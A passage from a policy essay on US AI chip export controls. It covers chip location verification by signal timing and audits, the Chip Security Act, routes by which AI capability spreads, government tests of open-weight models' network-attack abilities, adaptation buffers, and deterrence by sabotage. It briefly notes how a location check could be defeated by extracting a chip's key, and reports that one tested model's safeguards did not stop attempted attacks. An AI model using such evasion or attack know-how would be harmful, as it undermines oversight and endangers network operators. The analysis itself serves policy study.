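Because inspectors are scarce, several proposals would have the chips themselves provide evidence. In the simplest, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

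Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance in kilometres = 300 × time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore contacts one of the chips in Johor and receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight. The buyer can only delay a reply, so a fast one is strong evidence that the chip is not in China.

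A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres from the server. That range includes much of southern China, but a busy network could also delay a reply from Johor. The method therefore needs trusted servers near the data centres. It works worst close to the Chinese border, where even a small delay makes it impossible to tell which side the chip is on.

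The test also locates the key rather than the chip, so someone who extracted the key could leave it in Malaysia and send the chip elsewhere. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to make extraction very difficult. Some customers keep their machines offline for good security reasons, and those chips cannot reply, so a missing reply should prompt an inspection rather than count as proof of smuggling. Even a perfect location check would not show whether someone in Beijing was using the chip remotely.

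Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had already developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes it as software that customers use to monitor their chips across data centres, and that could indicate which country the chips are in. A smuggler has no reason to install such software, so it would help most if sellers made installation a condition of sale.

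### Audits and hardware that reports how a chip is used

An auditor who visits a data centre can check chips' serial numbers without new technology, and needs to check only a sample. Suppose the owner of 8,000 chips has sent 1,000 of them to China. If the auditor picks 20 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93 per cent. If only ten chips are missing, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. Audits are therefore better at catching the large diversions that matter militarily than the theft of a few chips.

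The calculation assumes that the auditor can see any chip immediately. An owner who gets a week's notice has time to prepare an explanation or bring chips back, and Megaspeed's blocked inspections show that an owner may refuse altogether. A seller can respond to a refusal by ending sales, as Nvidia did, but that does not recover the chips it has already sold.

More ambitious proposals would have chips record and report their own activity. Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement of which basic software they are running, a process called attestation, which reassures customers that nobody has tampered with the software. A future chip could also record how much it has calculated and which other chips it was connected to. A cloud company could then prove that a customer's chips had never worked together in a group above the 12 million TPP limit, without revealing the customer's data.

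Such records could show that someone had trained a large model, but it would be much harder to show what the model was for, since civilian and military models use the same arithmetic. Secure hardware also takes years to design, and its owner could try to break its security in private for as long as the hardware lasted. If engineers overcame these problems, rival states might use the same hardware to verify a treaty.

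### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, or moved within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has been illegally diverted. The department could choose the method, such as timed signals, site audits or company statements.

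Also within a year, the department would have to issue a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed where it should, or when someone has tampered with it. The department would have up to two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and a further two years to require them, if it chose to. If the Act became law in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. The bill would not help to find chips already abroad unless their owners moved them again.

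In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

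Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account does not settle the matter. But much of the association's objection does not apply to the committee's text, which requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect, and site audits are plainly feasible. The objection is stronger against hardware that records how a chip is used. Timed signals fall between the two, because the physics is simple but protecting the keys and installing trusted servers in enough places would take work.

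Security is a more serious concern. Any extra way to communicate with a chip gives attackers another target, and foreign customers may suspect that the American government will use it to spy on them or switch off their chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features, and its security chief argued that building in kill switches would help hackers.

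These fears apply less to the bill than to what might follow it, because a timed signal need not carry customer data or be able to stop a chip. Foster plans stricter legislation that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect and operate. A fault in the licensing system, or an attack on it, could then shut down whole data centres. After the Fable 5 episode, allied governments would also have good reason to worry about a deliberate shutdown.

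Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. This criticism is fair, and the department could address it in its regulations without a change to the law. Rehman also notes that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms, and that the committee's text permits but does not require the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, an officer who finds a chip may have to ask the seller where it was supposed to be.

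On 9 December 2026, Congress was close to passing the annual defence bill, which still included the Chip Security Act. Negotiators may have changed the committee's deadlines.

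## How far does AI spread despite the controls, and what is a delay worth?

If the Chip Security Act worked perfectly, BIS would know the location of every new American AI chip abroad. AI would still spread, because people can obtain a strong model, or the means to build one, without importing a restricted chip. Export controls can slow the spread but are unlikely to stop it, so their value depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use the time gained.

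### Six channels

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available in every country at once. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but it has no practical way to enforce the licence against someone who runs a copy in private.

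Training a model of a given standard also takes less and less computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, was trained with a fifth as many and scored about 20 points higher on the index.

Developers can copy some of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means putting many questions to the model and training their own on its answers. The

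 closed model's weights never leave its owner's servers. Since early 2026, American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) treats distillation as a widely accepted technique and the accusations as politics. It reports that the White House issued a memorandum against the practice in April, that both houses of Congress took up bills, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to coordinate their defences. It is hard to tell how much of Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, because a developer that breaks a rival's terms of service has a strong reason to hide it.

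China also makes its own AI chips, though they are much weaker than American ones. David Feith, who argues for the controls in a Hudson Institute text, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer. He thinks the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027.

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad that they could not import. These rentals were probably worth much more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China, but they should shrink if BIS can enforce its November 2026 rule.

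Finally, researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. They think efficiency improvements now spread mainly through employees who switch companies. This kind of spread is hard to measure, because one engineer who remembers which experiments failed may help a rival more than 50 who don't.

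### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help the leading laboratories as well as their followers. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders keep advancing. They express this as:

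performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into computer operations and f_a converts operations into a model's performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a for everyone who has access to them.

Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better image-recognition algorithms halved the operations needed for a fixed accuracy about every nine months. Multiplied together, these rates would cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year. This is close to one case they report, in which the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

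Suppose that the same rate applies to language models, that a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on each new model, and that a follower spends $100 million.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's best model | What the follower's model would cost to train today | What the leader's model would cost to train today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $281 million | $356 million | $3.6 billion |
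| 2 | $79 million | $1.3 billion | $12.7 billion |
| 4 | $6 million | $16 billion | $161 billion |

The follower matches today's best model after about 22 months. By then the leader can train a model that would cost $10 billion today, so it is still ten times ahead. A small group with $1 million would need about five and a half years to match today's best model. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap.

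The leader's advantage matters less once better performance stops being useful. If a munition's seeker already recognises 99 tanks out of 100, a better model adds little. A follower's army can then match the leader's at this task, even though the follower's laboratories remain years behind. In a direct contest, however, a small edge can decide the result. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, and the contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks is similar.

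### What Kimi K3 and its successor could do

Governments have measured hacking more carefully than any other dangerous ability in open-weight models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

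One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The testers give a model a vulnerability, and it has to develop a working attack in stages, from crashing the program to running any code an attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu. K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

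The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal with an ordinary account, the difference between the models would therefore be smaller than these scores suggest. The test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's single success indicates that it could attack a small, badly protected company once somebody had given it access to the company's network, but it is weak evidence about a well-defended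 one.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, also found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2, though K3 solved none of the challenges in the hardest set. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason K3 lags behind the US models. A model trained on American models' answers would learn little about attacks those models refuse to carry out.

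If so, it was not much of an obstacle. Moonshot launched an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that is not meaningful with so few attempts. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version of the network once, and Mythos 5 narrowly failed to. Each success cost about $42.

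Five months after the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5 from foreigners, anyone could download a model that was about as good at this kind of attack. By then, the best models had improved further, as the performance effect would predict. Two newer OpenAI models had gotten through AISI's hardest network, which neither Mythos 5 nor the downloadable model could do.

### How far behind are the followers?

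Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since, while the hacking ability available to everyone has risen.

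Estimates in percentages and points have varied much more. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at a record low of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. By December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了* (2026) was reporting that China had fallen far behind. On an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the top American model scored 65 and the top Chinese one 47, a gap of 18 points, up from 4 in January.

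Part of the change came from Artificial Analysis revising its index in late October to include more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. The entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先*, notes that one Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version but fell sharply on the new one. He thinks the new tests may have exposed weaknesses that older ones missed. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. New American models therefore seem to account for about six points of the gap.

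A follower can also be close behind in general but far behind at one dangerous task. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, counted 12 wins for Kimi K3 over Anthropic's Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. In the same month, K3 failed to achieve full code execution even once.

Even the longer estimates of the delay are shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. Huxiu cites a calculation that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. At the rate of progress assumed in the table above, a laboratory with a thirty-sixth of the leader's computing power would need almost three years to catch up through efficiency alone. Chinese developers usually take well under a year, so they are probably gaining a lot from published research, distillation and rented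 chips. The ratio also matters less than it appears to, because leaders use much of their computing power to serve customers rather than to train models.

### Have chip controls slowed China?

Some of the best evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese AI comes from people in the Chinese industry. In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and named the American controls as one constraint. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst's suggestion that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. They had a motive to exaggerate, but they would be unlikely to lobby for chips they did not need.

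Chinese chips have not made up the shortfall. If Feith's figures are right, a Chinese company needs five to eight of Huawei's best chips to replace one of Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of them. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," the consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent. American restrictions also limit how far Chinese chipmakers can expand, according to the same article. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a laboratory with too few chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer users.

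A shortage of chips may have raised the price of Chinese models. In July, AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with an American model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. By December, according to Huxiu, Zhipu's newer GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't prove that the shortage raised prices, but they do show that Chinese models are no longer reliably cheaper.

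Limited capital may also explain the lag. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years. Many Chinese start-ups could not have matched American spending even if they had been free to buy any chip.

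There is also good evidence that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. Before DeepSeek V4 launched, DeepSeek and Huawei engineers worked together to make it run on Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to it on launch day. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* calls V4 the first leading Chinese model designed with domestic chips in mind from the start. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that the United States is out of China's AI chip market.

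But it is easier to switch to new chips for running a model than for training one. Eye on China cites several sources who think DeepSeek trained V4 on a mixture of Nvidia H800s and Huawei chips. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before the first controls on AI chips, so it would have developed some of these products anyway, though the controls gave Chinese developers a reason to use them sooner.

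DeepSeek's earlier success is weaker evidence against chip controls than it first appears, because the controls still let Chinese developers buy a great deal of American hardware. The company trained V3 on H800s, which the first rules allowed. Nvidia also sold Chinese customers hundreds of thousands of H20s, earning between $12 billion and $15 billion from them in 2024, according to Brookings.

The controls have probably reduced how much computing Chinese laboratories can do. Their effect on the quality of the best Chinese models is smaller and less certain, because developers made up for some of the shortfall in other ways.

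DW reports that Chinese firms turned to open models built on "good enough" technology when American curbs kept the best chips from them. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment under partial hardware constraints. Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open-weight models, so slowing these companies also slows improvement in the models that terrorists and small states can download. But if the controls also led them to publish their weights, the controls helped spread the technology to everyone else, which complicates the case for them as a non-proliferation measure.

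The balance may be changing as AI takes over more AI research. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 per cent. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that leading laboratories might use their models as automated researchers and so improve their efficiency faster than others. A laboratory short of chips could then train less and also run fewer of these researchers. Qi thinks this could become more important than distillation or engineering skill. The last few months fit that view, but they would look much the same if there had only been a burst of American releases.

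### A delay as time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that a government cannot keep a particular AI ability from everyone indefinitely. It can monitor the most advanced models at any given time, since only a few companies have the huge clusters needed to build them. But to deny everyone a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to control more people and more ordinary equipment every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a field, because soil contains traces of uranium.

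The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that uranium controls required an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Toner proposes that governments treat the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer begins when tests make it clear that an ability is coming and ends when anyone can use it. Governments can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying the ability's spread or by forecasting the ability earlier. Better forecasting restricts nobody, but it helps only if somebody acts on the warning.

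*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to prepare for harmful uses of AI. Avoidance makes an attempt less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the wider consequences if it does. Suppose criminals plan to use an open-weight model to shut down an electricity company. The government can make them less likely to try by detecting intrusions better and agreeing with other countries to prosecute offenders. The company can defend itself by using AI to find its own weaknesses and by sharing warnings with other companies. If the attack succeeds anyway, spare equipment and a practised repair plan can get the power back on sooner.

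None of these measures requires control over the model, and most of them also help against attackers who don't use AI. Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to road safety in Britain, where speed limits and public campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths.

The same reasoning applies to a military build-up. In the earlier example, loitering munitions threatened a neighbour's parked aircraft. If export controls delayed the munitions' recognition software by a year, the neighbour could build concrete shelters for its aircraft. It would then have less to fear from a sudden attack and less reason to bomb the launch sites first. If it built nothing, the delay would only postpone the danger.

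### Giving Mythos to defenders first

The clearest attempt to use an adaptation buffer began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a preview of Mythos to selected organisations that protect software and networks, not to the public. AISI counts the preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic reported the preview had independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If Anthropic had released it to everyone at once, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while software companies were still repairing them.

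The head start lasted roughly seven months, from April until Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November. That model matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Finding unknown flaws is a somewhat different task, so the defenders may still have some of their lead. They also lost some time to the June shut-off.

Delaying the spread of AI protects only organisations that fix their vulnerabilities in time. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that leading models may be finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, but a hospital may have to keep using an old scanner for years even though its manufacturer no longer updates it.

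Suppose defenders repair 10 per cent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After seven months, 48 of every 100 are still vulnerable. If controls on chips or models delayed attackers by another six months, the number would fall to 25. If defenders repaired only 2 per cent a month, the same delay would reduce the number from 87 to 77. A delay is worth more when defenders work quickly, so export controls and spending on security strengthen each other.

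Choosing who gets early access is also difficult. A short list keeps the model from leaking but leaves out small water companies, schools and most foreign governments, which often have the weakest defences. They still benefit indirectly when the makers of their software fix it, if they install the updates. A longer list helps more of them but gives spies more accounts to steal.

### Is delay enough?

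The best reason to think so is that the leaders keep renewing their advantage. Open-weight models have become much better at hacking, but AISI finds that they remain several months behind closed ones. If this continues, defenders with access to the best models will have better tools than attackers who rely on downloads. They will also know in advance what open models will be able to do. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed ones in 2027. Leading companies can also run more copies of their models, which would help defenders even if the models stopped improving.

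Attackers also still depend on old weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and that AI did not get attackers into networks with sound basic security. The National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. An organisation that spent a few months on routine security fixes would be much safer, even without a special model.

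However, the argument depends on the attacker having to wait for an open-weight model. A state with its own leading laboratory does not have to wait, and neither does one that can get an account with an American company under false pretences, as the Chinese group did in 2025. The defenders may also be unable to use the better model if their supplier's filters block their requests or a government cuts off their access.

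A buffer can also end without warning. Toner notes that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. If those models' weights were already public, nobody would have had time to prepare.

Test results can also encourage complacency. In July 2026, a minister who read that Kimi K3 had failed all 41 tasks at the last stage might have concluded that open models were no serious threat. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, published the same month, was a better guide to what Moonshot would release in the autumn. Officials also face a political temptation to favour chip controls over repairs, because it is easier to count the chips kept out of China than the hospitals that have repaired their systems.

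Delay therefore comes closest to being enough where a few companies can quickly fix most of the world's software, as with browsers and phones. It is much less adequate for power grids and hospitals, which replace equipment slowly. Biology may be the hardest case. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Toner's suggested preparations include broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and facilities that can rapidly expand vaccine production. Governments would need years to develop some of these, so they would have to start well before a dangerous open-weight model was only seven months away.

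## Do AI export controls make war less likely or only preserve a lead?

Slowing the spread of a dangerous AI ability gives people time to prepare for it, but that doesn't mean withholding chips from China makes a war with China less likely. The American licensing policy for AI chips is in a section of the Export Administration Regulations called "Regional stability", a title that suggests that the controls reduce the risk of war. When the Bureau of Industry and Security amended that section in January 2026 to allow H200 sales to China, it cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority".

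BIS also said the conditions on those sales were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply in a way that would harm US national security. It compared China's computers with America's and did not discuss Taiwan, Japan or any other neighbour of China. An official working through the Wassenaar questions would have compared China's forces with its neighbours' and asked whether anyone might feel pressed to strike first.

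The "regional stability" heading is little evidence by itself that the chip controls are meant to prevent war, since BIS gives the same reason for controlling many items, including some thermal cameras. In October 2022 BIS gave a more military reason for the chip controls, saying that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. Keeping a lead and preventing war are also compatible aims if the lead deters war.

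### The argument for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for such a lead in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wants a coalition of democracies to secure its own supply of chips, block or delay its adversaries' supply, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that stopped trying to compete. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, contrasts this with Amodei's 2017 warning that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

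For denial to make war less likely, four things have to be true:

1. The computing power withheld would let China shift the military balance.
2. China cannot replace it with something as dangerous.
3. China does not read the denial as preparation for an attack.
4. The delay lasts long enough to matter.

If each of these four were 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all four would be only 24 per cent. Being wrong about how China interprets the denial would be worse than being wrong about the other three, because the controls could then make war more likely.

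### Would the chips shift the military balance?

China's armed forces have wanted American chips. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown University found 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020, and nearly all were American designs. Reuters reported in January 2024 that military bodies and universities with military ties had kept buying restricted Nvidia chips after the 2022 controls, usually a few at a time. But public tenders cover only part of what an army buys.

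According to Reuters, researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science also adapted an American model, Meta's open-weight Llama, into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no way to take the weights back.

Some of the weapons that matter most do not need a large data centre. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Chinese minicomputer to find targets on its own. The largest Orin module performs about 138 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a total processing performance of about 1,100, less than a quarter of the original export control threshold. China's nuclear build-up does not depend on AI chips either. SIPRI estimates that China's stockpile grew from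 410 warheads in January 2023 to about 600 in January 2025, while the chip controls were in force.

Large amounts of computing power would help an army search satellite images of a whole ocean, run thousands of hacking agents at once or train its own leading models. The controls therefore mainly affect the military uses that could be very valuable but that armies have tested least. The Cairo Review objects that the companies building China's best models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military, but the army can download the weights those companies publish.

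The essay is more persuasive in its argument about rented chips, which is that probably no government would let its armed forces send sensitive data to a foreign cloud company. If that is right, the November 2026 rule on data centres mostly affects civilian developers, though they could still train a model abroad that the army later used at home.

### Can China replace what it cannot buy?

When chips are scarce, a government can give its army first claim on them. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, enough to fill 68 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3. If the army took one in 20 of those chips, it could fill three such clusters, and companies and universities would bear the rest of the shortage. Limiting the total supply of chips is therefore a poor way to disarm a state that is willing to ration civilian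 use.

Export controls would make more sense if China's military strength came to depend on how fast its whole AI industry advanced. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources but argues that developers adapt to any single restriction. It recommends adding limits on who may query advanced models and checks on cloud customers, since an adversary would find it harder to get around several controls at once.

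China could offset an American lead in AI without using AI itself. If Chinese leaders feared that American AI would find their missiles, they could build more missiles or keep them ready to launch at the first warning of an attack. Either step would restore deterrence, but more missiles would cost money, and with missiles ready to launch on warning, a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

### How denial looks from Beijing

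Jervis developed the idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself often make another state less safe, and the second state's response makes the first less safe in turn. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. Although refusing to sell something adds nothing to the seller's forces, it can persuade the buyer that it will be weaker next year than it is now, which gives the buyer a reason to fight sooner.

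Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is the most worrying precedent. The United States froze Japanese assets that July, after Japan moved into southern Indochina, and the freeze cut off the American oil that Japan relied on. The Japanese navy had reserves for roughly two years, so its leaders could calculate when their ships would run out of fuel. They attacked in December, although many of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

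The comparison with oil breaks down in one important respect. A fleet burns its oil, but a data centre can keep using the same chips for years, so China would not run out of computing power by a particular date. China also expects its own chips to improve, which gives it a reason to wait if it thinks it can catch up. If it expected to fall further behind forever, it would have a reason to act. The permanent lead that some supporters of denial promise would therefore give China the strongest motive for war.

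Chinese officials' public complaints are mostly about trade and development. After BIS issued its rule on data centres, a foreign ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the United States had stretched the concept of national security. Neither ministry described the rule as preparation for an attack. Governments do not announce all their fears, but China also turned away most of the H200s it could have had in 2026, which a government expecting war soon would hardly do.

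That could change over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips, including those that American laboratories use. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI that would give them a decisive advantage, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. Export controls also add to this risk because they have already cut Chinese companies off from much of the supply of advanced Taiwanese chips that a war would interrupt, so China has less to lose. A war would still do China enormous harm in other ways, so this probably changes the calculation only a little.

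### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), treats one state's attempt to dominate AI as a danger in itself. Its authors are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of a training-data company. They expect that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project, which might start with hacking and escalate to missile strikes. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

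They pair this deterrence between great powers with non-proliferation, which includes tracking AI chips and guarding model weights to keep them from terrorists and other "rogue actors". Chip controls with that purpose could suit China as well as the United States, but by their reasoning, controls meant to give the United States a commanding lead would invite Chinese sabotage.

Nuclear retaliation normally follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage under MAIM would be preventive, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr note in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), so a state would have to judge how far a rival's research had got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. If 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects were close to superintelligence, and spies recognised 80 per cent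 of those but wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the rest, they would raise the alarm about 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If every alarm led to sabotage, about 70 per cent of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise finds that stability would require each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learn to resist hacking, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. It regards this as dangerously unstable, because a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country is either terrifying or hard to believe.

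A forum post, *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, goes further and claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is mathematically doubtful, because every game with finitely many players and choices has such an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. However, an equilibrium in which both sides often sabotage each other would be stable only in this mathematical sense. The post also raises the risk of miscalculation, which is a more serious objection.

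Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* supports the first half of the reply, noting that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. The second half is less secure. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, divides the theory into three claims, the first of which concerns what China would expect to happen to it if America built superintelligence. The Cairo Review thought in 2025 that Chinese officials knew about the American talk of decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. A state that does not yet believe AI would give its rival such an advantage has no reason to sabotage the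 rival's efforts to build it.

Chip controls affect MAIM's prospects in two ways. They widen the American lead, which gives China more to fear. They also push Chinese laboratories towards domestic chips, which leaves American officials knowing less about China's computing, because Nvidia can help locate its own products but not Huawei's.

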